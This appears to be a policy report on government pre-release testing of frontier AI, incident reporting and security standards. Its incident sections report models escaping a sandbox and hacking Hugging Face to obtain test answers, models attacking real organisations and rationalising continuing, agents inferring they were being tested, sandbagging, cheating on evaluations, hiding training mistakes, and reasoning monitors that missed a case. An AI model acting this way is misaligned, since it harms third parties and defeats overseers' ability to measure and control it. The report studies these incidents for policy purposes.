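Officials first had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and choose a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", organisations that receive it before other customers. The government helps choose these partners. One aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure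 strengthen their defences before attackers have the same model.

The order bars the government from using this part of it to require a licence or approval for new models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of the voluntary tests. The news came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official who confirmed the news did not explain which measures the government would use or how it would report the results.

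The White House discussed the framework with selected companies the next day. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who described those meetings for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit staff access and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials asked companies to submit models close to their final form.

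Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will receive, but it leaves less time for fixes. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took months and several rounds of changes. A 30-day review could be long enough to measure a model's hacking skills and warn infrastructure operators, but it is probably too short for repeated changes like these.

The framework also excludes open models. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Infrastructure operators may therefore have only a few months after a closed model's release before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability.

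### Why keep the framework secret?

The order made the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had no plan to publish the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Without it, they could not see which models were covered or who would receive early access to the most powerful ones.

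The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release in a letter obtained by Semafor. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything of substance was blacked out. There is no sign that the full text has become public since.

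Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. That claim goes further than the order, which makes participation voluntary. The group's point about favouritism is stronger, because outsiders who can't see the criteria can't tell whether officials apply them equally to a friendly company and one that has quarrelled with the administration.

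The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. A blog post from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) accepts that a government may want to be vague about new capabilities while it prepares a response, but warns that too much secrecy would create mistrust abroad and prevent people outside government from helping.

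These reasons apply to some parts of the framework much more than others.

| Part of the process | What the public knows | Strength of the case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Nothing; they are classified | Strong, because developers or foreign governments could exploit them |
| Threshold for a covered model | Nothing; officials share it with developers when they see fit | Fair, though a developer needs it to plan a release |
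| Length of access and rules for storage | Up to 30 days; other details from unnamed sources | Weak, apart from technical details of the storage |
| Participating companies | Some of the companies invited to the August meeting | Weak |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Nothing | Weak, because a hospital or bank can't tell whether it could qualify |
| Results for each model | No announced plan for reporting them | Strong until the company fixes a flaw, weaker afterwards |

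### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) accepts that the tests should stay classified. But it objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the authority and expertise to catch a mistake. It also criticizes the lack of published criteria for the trusted partners.

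The NSA had the same double role with the Orange Book, but companies could read that standard and argue about what a phrase meant. A developer that disagrees with the NSA about a secret threshold has much less basis for challenging it.

The federation proposes that government-funded research centres run by outside organisations carry out the assessments. Its candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP.

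This would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient assessor. But these centres rely heavily on defence funding, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. An extra assessor would also use up part of a 30-day review. The federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts, but it would still need to show that they could finish quickly enough.

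The second proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners according to the work they do. A regional power company could then see what it needed to qualify without the government revealing anything about its tests.

Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, made a similar point about CAISI's own evaluations. In a LinkedIn comment reported by Cybersecurity Dive, he said CAISI must publish what it tests for, not only whom it tests with. CAISI could do this in general terms. For example, it could say that it tests whether a model can break into a company network without help, which would inform customers without revealing the test questions to developers.

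### Money, staff and computing power

Transformer reported in July that CAISI has about $15 million this year. That includes $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. One bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a separate draft bill would authorise $100 million.

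Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered but none from CAISI. That fits the difference in their resources, but CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that were classified or that the companies left out.

A shortage of computing power can distort test results. Evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, partly to save money. AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable the agents appeared and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. An attacker with a large budget could therefore get more out of a model than a government tester with a small budget. The tester might then wrongly place a dangerous model below a threshold.

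Testing dangerous models also requires a secure environment. AISI has had to strengthen its testing systems after agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its evaluations. Secure testing will probably become more expensive as models improve.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform and tested what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of the agent's human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

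A model that knows a government institute is testing it could behave more carefully than usual or hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. OpenClaw's inferences do not show that it did either, but testers can no longer assume that an agent can't tell when such an institute is testing it. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

Cheating distorts results in the other direction, by inflating scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. For example, an agent that finds the answer to a hacking exercise in a file the testers left accessible scores a success without hacking anything. Testers can catch this by reading the log of the agent's actions, and AISI has released software to help them. A developer or regulator who sees only the final score could overestimate or underestimate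 the model's ability.

### Consent and politics

CAISI depends on the companies' cooperation because no law requires developers to submit a model or act on what CAISI finds. The outside auditors promised in September's White House Accord will answer to company boards. Companies have reasons to take part. They get free expert testing, and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton wrote that the company would apply the lessons directly to how it designs and releases AI. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive called the agreements a form of political insurance for businesses that buy AI from these companies.

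Anthropic's experience suggests that working with the government on testing gives a company little protection. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, although it had worked with CAISI since 2024. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) links his removal to officials' concerns about his ties to the company.

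The dispute does not appear to have stopped the testing, since Anthropic's agreement was still in force in May. The clearer harm was the loss of a well-regarded director who had worked in the industry. Other researchers may now hesitate to leave frontier developers for CAISI, which would weaken one of the main ways practical knowledge reaches government.

Test results can have little influence on government decisions, as a separate conflict showed. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026) described the resulting ban on foreign users of Fable 5 as chaotic. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Yet Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between senior officials, business leaders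 and other advisers. Companies have less reason to spend months helping government testers if officials then make decisions without using the results.

### Has a test changed a standard?

Joint testing has changed products, but no published standard has visibly changed because of a particular test result. CAISI and AISI both want their work to lead to best practices, and CAISI is part of NIST, which should make it easier to turn test results into standards. But NIST's recent AI publications came from other work. NIST says AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release, came from workshops with practitioners and a review of existing research. AI 800-3 makes a statistical argument about how to analyse evaluation results.

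The closest thing to a standard drawn from testing is guidance on how to test. CAISI founded an international network of government testing bodies in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of practices that the network's members recommend for automated evaluations, along with questions they had not settled. The list presumably reflects members' experience, but it is meant for evaluators measuring models rather than developers securing them.

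AISI moved closer to advising developers in October 2026. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes new technical guidance on problems that arise while companies train and evaluate frontier models. AISI presents the guidance as its view of which practices the industry most urgently needs and how the institute will help develop them, so it is more a plan for future standards than a standard companies could adopt now.

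NIST's planned SP 800-53 overlay for single AI agents would be a good place to apply what CAISI learned from testing ChatGPT Agent. The overlay could require developers to test the whole product, including its ordinary software, and to check whether flaws that seem harmless alone are dangerous in combination. OpenAI has already published the general finding, so NIST could cite it as the reason for these requirements without revealing anything new to attackers.

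## Do AI companies report incidents and threats to governments?

AI companies tell governments about some incidents and threats, but mostly when and how they choose. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google admitted that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. In their public accounts, the companies rarely say whether or when they told a government.

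Companies make three kinds of report, and the usual recipient is different for each.

| What the company reports | Example | Usual recipient | Is the report compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or near-harm caused by a model | A model under test breaks into a real company | The victim, and in some cases a state office or the EU's AI Office | Only for certain serious incidents |
| Misuse by outsiders | A criminal uses a chatbot to plan a hacking campaign | Police, security agencies and other AI companies | Mostly not in the United States, though companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house |
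| A software flaw found by a model | A model finds a way into a widely used program | The program's maker | Generally not for the finder |

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking and put the models in a test environment with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for them and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called this an unprecedented cyber incident.

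Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

That announcement led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each exercise, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional target. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet. Claude, which had been told that it was offline, attacked real organisations. The two victims that Anthropic managed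 to reach had not noticed the attacks.

Anthropic's first search missed some relevant records. The company found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR, the non-profit evaluator it had asked to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Irregular had run similar tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Meta confirmed its incident after a press report and blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular. On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins, also after a newspaper asked about them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

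In a separate case, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got into non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Officials were not aware of the agent reaching any personal Medicare information.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | Notice to a government | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
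| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | About five days, ending 13 July | Date unknown, and accounts conflict | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; by OpenAI, date unknown | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | April or later | 23–24 July | None mentioned | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | None mentioned | By 10 September |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | Reportedly May | Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown | Early August |
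| Meta, in Irregular's tests | Reportedly May | Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google, in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare service | 18 June | Unknown | Australia told, date unknown | By early October |

Companies with gaps in the fourth column may still have informed governments. OpenAI's July announcement didn't mention any contact with officials either, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The president's science adviser also received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Anthropic may also have contacted officials without publicising it.

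It is also unclear when OpenAI noticed. The company says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the team found the activity itself, but after the FBI had been notified. A dated report to a public body would have settled when OpenAI noticed.

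### One fault, four announcements

Irregular later confirmed that the incidents involving it at all four companies came from the same problem. The public learned this over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). At first the disclosures looked like several companies separately losing control of their models. Later they looked more like one supplier's badly configured network, which is much easier to fix.

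An official who received all four reports in late July could have connected them at once and warned anyone else using the same kind of test. Instead, OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic to begin its search within two days, and Irregular told the affected developers. Anthropic's first three incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months until OpenAI described its own, which is good evidence that incident reports are useful.

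Google believed that its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of these cases, notes that Google's reasons were that the model had caused no harm and had stopped by itself. But a near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster, and it was also useful to learn that the model stopped, since one of Anthropic's older models continued after identifying its target as real.

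Britain's AISI disclosed an incident of its own much faster. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing took unapproved action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It published a technical paper about a week later, reporting that the agents' attempts against real people and organisations had failed.

### What the companies changed

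Anthropic's explanation changed over time. On 30 July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It later withdrew the strong claim that Claude had believed this. When its researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

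In a simulated version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models' output correctly described the exercise as a simulation.

In its investigation, Anthropic also tested several automated monitors on the records of the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. This finding would be useful to anyone writing government controls for AI agents, but it was not available when Anthropic published its first account.

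Anthropic has since strengthened its monitoring and set requirements for outside testers that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research. It also plans closer monitoring and a more centralised incident response, according to its technical report. After the Medicare case, OpenAI also gave staff a way to intervene immediately if a model in training uses the internet improperly.

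Reporting has become more regular too. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no public information about an Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic is now setting criteria for what it will publish and when. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced its own reporting procedure and disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one of them, models had tried to hide mistakes during training.

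Any OpenAI employee can flag a case under the company's procedure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations take longer and have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been one of these, so the cases outsiders most need to know about have the least firm deadlines. The procedure covers disclosure to the public and does not entitle any government to a report.

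Some governments responded quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published advice for businesses and public bodies three days after OpenAI's announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, traces the White House's voluntary hacking tests to the order signed in June, so they were not a response to these disclosures. September's White House Accord included a promise about unintended access, but the detailed lessons would be most useful in NIST's planned controls for AI developers.

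### Misuse by outsiders

AI companies have been more willing to publish reports about criminals and foreign spies who use their models. OpenAI has done so since February 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that what it believed was a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before it published the report, and had banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

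These reports help officials see what attackers are trying. They are easier to publish than reports of a company's own mistakes, because someone else is at fault and the company has usually stopped the attack. They can't show how common misuse is, since a company counts only what it catches and chooses which cases to describe. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report left out technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other defenders could have searched for in their own records.

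A company can report only the misuse it detects. Some business customers insist that AI companies keep none of their data, which makes suspicious accounts harder to investigate. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to share information with each other about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from attackers, and worrying capabilities. For example, if one company found a phrase that makes its model give dangerous advice about viruses, it could warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness, before the phrase spreads.

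Governments are not parties to the agreement, and members keep what they exchange confidential. All four companies with incidents in Irregular's tests were members. The agreement may have helped them in ways that were not made public, but Anthropic credits OpenAI's public statement, not a private warning, with prompting its search.

### Software flaws and the CVE catalogue

When an AI company's model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the company normally tells the software's maker first and keeps the flaw private until it is fixed. OpenAI did this with the flaw its models had used to get online. The maker's release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws, according to Willison. Companies may also tell governments early about unusually serious discoveries. Anthropic briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other officials on Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious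 flaws in nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

Most publicly known security flaws end up in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE runs with money from CISA. The catalogue gives each flaw a number, so that a hospital, its software supplier and a government agency know they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations assign many of these numbers. OpenAI already has a policy for assigning them.

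A new plan would give AI companies a larger role in the catalogue. The argument for it is that the catalogue needs to keep up with the many flaws their models quickly find. The companies could help check for duplicates and decide how to label flaws found by machines. But somebody still has to confirm that each flaw is real and repair it, and assigning numbers faster would not much help that person, who is often a volunteer maintaining the software in their spare time.

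The CVE catalogue is also poorly suited to recording how a model behaves. The flaw that let OpenAI's models onto the internet can have a CVE number because the software's maker can fix it, but the models' willingness to use it against another company is not a flaw in any one version of a program. OpenAI's CVE policy likewise directs reports of AI safety issues to separate channels.

### What the law requires

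California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already impose reporting duties on frontier developers. A third law, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covers companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology, but they don't have to comply until the government issues a detailed rule.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | State of the duty |
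|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
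| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Begins only when a final rule takes effect; CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026 |

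The Hugging Face break-in was arguably not reportable under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

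OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not escape, so the exception for tests may not apply. Deception is harder to show, since the models may have just used every route they could find. The last condition is harder still to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law covers it, even though the purpose of a report is to start such an investigation. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition.

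Under SB 53, a company does not have to report even the theft of its most capable model's weights as a critical safety incident unless the theft leads to death or injury. By then, the report would be of little use to anyone trying to stop the thief. When a report is required, it needs to include little more than a date and a short description. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year.

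The EU code is broader. Companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. They must describe the causes and their response, send updates every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. Those updates would have been useful in Anthropic's case, because the first explanation turned out to be incomplete.

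OpenAI has signed the code, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. This weakens the company's argument that it had no clear standard for reporting misbehaving models. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, at least for the released model involved. It is less clear whether the code also covers an internal prototype that was never on the European market. Companies report to officials in confidence, so OpenAI and Google, which also signed, may have complied without the public knowing. Meta refused to sign and has to meet the Act's looser deadline in some other way.

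CIRCIA would put the main reporting duty on the victim. If Hugging Face were large enough to qualify, it would have to report the break-in to CISA. OpenAI might have to report the intrusion into its own research network, but Congress wrote the law with outside hackers in mind, so OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether a company's own model can be an intruder.

### Why companies hold back

A report of an incident can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's models did, it would probably have broken the federal law against computer hacking. OpenAI has a good defense, since the law depends heavily on intent and nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. But victims can also sue for negligence, and a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to say as little as possible.

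Companies also have a competitive reason to stay silent, because a detailed account of how a model escaped may reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the company trains it. Disclosure can also hurt a company's reputation, since a company that discloses everything can look more dangerous than one that discloses nothing. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Google avoided nearly two months of bad publicity by waiting, although the eventual headlines were probably worse.

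Congress tried to remove some of these fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits for sharing signs of a cyber attack with the government or other companies. It also exempts this sharing from competition law and the information from freedom of information requests. Regulators generally can't use the information to punish the company that supplied it. Companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

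For example, under the Act an AI company could pass on the internet addresses and methods of a group using its model to attack banks. The Act would help less with an account of how the company's own model had attacked a bank. It might cover the description of the attack, but it does not excuse the attack itself. A user's attempt to design a biological weapon falls outside the Act because it is not a cyber threat.

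The protection has also lapsed twice. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. After another gap of a few days, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. A company deciding whether to share sensitive information needs to know that the protection won't lapse in the next budget dispute.

Legal protection does not guarantee that people will share information. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the volume of threat information shared through the department's automated programme had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, even though the Act was in force throughout. Much of the fall happened because one federal agency, on which the programme had depended heavily, stopped contributing.

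### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a reporting scheme, and in 1976 it handed the reports to NASA because pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences.

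Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument and flies at the wrong altitude. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days, and NASA's analysts remove the names before adding it to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it normally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. NASA also sends alerts when a report describes a danger that others might face. It has received more than two million reports.

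The scheme suits the problem with Irregular's tests, where several companies unknowingly had the same fault. But AI lacks most of the conditions that make the scheme work. No body in AI combines expertise with distance from enforcement as NASA does. CAISI is not a regulator, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. A company might therefore reasonably worry about where its report would end up.

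Anonymity is also harder for AI companies than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills would narrow the possible sources to two or three. Combining several companies' reports into one summary would help, but it would remove the detail that makes a report useful.

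The FAA can also offer to waive real penalties that pilots face. AI companies currently face few penalties for a near miss, so a promise of leniency gives them less reason to report. Aviation also requires airlines to report accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently. After the 2026 incidents, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and staff, but the company still chose the investigator and agreed the terms.

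### What governments can offer in return

Companies have more reason to report if they get something in return. Drawing partly on their interviews, Mitch and colleagues identify several kinds of help government could give developers, including intelligence about attackers. For example, a company may see only a strange login, while an intelligence agency may know that the foreign group behind it has just broken into two of the company's competitors.

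Governments could also give developers more access to government penetration testing, in which skilled staff try to break into a company's systems with its permission. Government testers may be the only people who know how foreign intelligence services work, which matters when testing defences against those services. Third, governments could help vet staff. An AI company can check a job applicant's references, but it has no lawful way to find out whether a foreign government is pressuring the applicant's family.

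These offers have drawbacks. Intelligence agencies may be unable to share what they know with staff who lack security clearances, and vetting could exclude talented foreign researchers. Mitch and colleagues expect voluntary cooperation to improve security only in particular areas and only at companies that take part. All three compulsory or certified schemes they sketch require incident reporting.

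## How should AI risk standards be designed in the light of this record?

Mitch and colleagues propose four models for securing frontier AI. In the mildest, companies regulate themselves and the government helps where it can, through intelligence briefings, penetration testing and staff vetting. In the other three, a regulator, a federal buyer or an industry body has the power to penalise a company for weak security.

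### RAND's four models

Under the strictest model, government would enforce the standards. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator, which would sort developers into tiers by how much computing they used to train their models. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train would have the heaviest duties. Fines would start at $100,000 for faults such as gaps in documentation. Wilful negligence would bring a fine of at least $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem.

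Mitch and colleagues would cap a developer's total fines at a share of its revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would reach that cap after 38 days. After that, the regulator would have to rely on publicity or its power to halt training.

The second model, authorisation for federal use, would extend FedRAMP to developers whose models federal agencies use. It would cover how a company develops a model as well as the service that agencies buy. The White House budget office was to create the scheme by adding to its policy on secure software. It has since withdrawn that policy, so the scheme would need a new basis.

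Under industry-led certification, developers would form a consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes a register of certified models. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping the burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
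| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are open to question. Government enforcement gets the top rating for security, yet its requirements aim at RAND's security levels SL3 and SL4, while the federal scheme would demand SL5 for models that handle secret data. In the study's summary, industry certification scores "high" for keeping the burden low, but a later table lists the burden as moderate.

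The "high" rating for compliance also assumes a capable regulator. CAISI is small, and understaffing has weakened similar regimes.

### Protecting model weights from a state attacker

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bypasses a developer's two-person approval rule by taking over the software account that copies weights automatically. The security team catches the intruders partway through. The developer now knows its rule has a gap, and other developers probably have the same one.

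| | Government enforcement | Federal authorisation | Industry certification | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirement | The Commerce Department and its regulator, drawing on NIST | FedRAMP's AI office, under White House policy | A committee of developers and security experts | Each company, perhaps using NIST guidance |
| Who checks | Government inspectors, with NSA or CISA staff simulating attacks | An accredited private assessor; officials decide | An accredited private auditor; an industry committee decides | The company, or testers it invites |
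| What follows a failure | A correction plan, then fines, publicity or a halt to training | A correction plan, then loss of federal business | A correction plan, then publicity and loss of the certificate | Whatever the company decides |
| How the lesson changes the text | The company reports within 72 hours; officials write a new rule after public comment | An advisory council recommends a new control | The committee amends the standard | The company edits its policy; NIST may revise voluntary guidance |

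Developers in the top tier would have to meet a list of specific controls and a general requirement to keep state attackers away from their weights. Inspectors could use the general requirement to make all of these developers close the gap involving automated accounts before the regulator changes the standard, and officials could add a specific rule later.

Federal authorisation would cover only developers that sell to agencies. A developer could also limit itself to routine government work and so need only the lowest level of security.

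The industry committee might write the best amendment, because its members run such systems. But a member that had not fixed its own automated accounts would help decide whether to require the fix, while the government's representatives would have no vote. Mitch and colleagues conclude from the electricity and payment card schemes that industry enforcement depends on powers granted by government. The card scheme is weak support for this, because card companies enforce their standard through contracts. In AI, cloud and chip suppliers have the most similar leverage, but they have little reason to turn away their largest customers.

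Under self-regulation, the developer could fix its own system that afternoon, but its competitors might never hear about the gap.

Government enforcement therefore suits this threat best, provided that Congress funds it. It is the only one of the four that covers developers unwilling to take part. The government's own hackers can also imitate a foreign intelligence service most realistically.

Industry can still do much of the drafting, as it does for electricity, and it has already started. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts SP 800-53 to defend against the most capable state attackers, with 43 controls in ten families. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, and about 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies.

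The SL5 Task Force's *security architecture* places systems with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of a protected network. Other research continues outside the enclaves. In the example above, the intruders would have to get into an enclave to reach the copying account. The standard is intended for 2028 or 2029, and its publication doesn't show that any developer has adopted it.

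It does begin to fill a gap. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with five existing sets of guidance, including SP 800-53. They found no explicit standard for several measures, among them monitoring how software interacts with the weights and having assessors regularly try to steal them.

### Choi's argument against a single standard

Choi draws a legal conclusion from NIST's history. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and some lawmakers want compliance with a NIST framework to settle the question. His argument against this has three steps:

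1. Software practice is too varied, and experts disagree too much about quality, for one standard to fit everybody.
2. NIST learned this from its own failures, so its frameworks avoid fixed requirements.
3. Compliance with such a framework therefore cannot define reasonable care.

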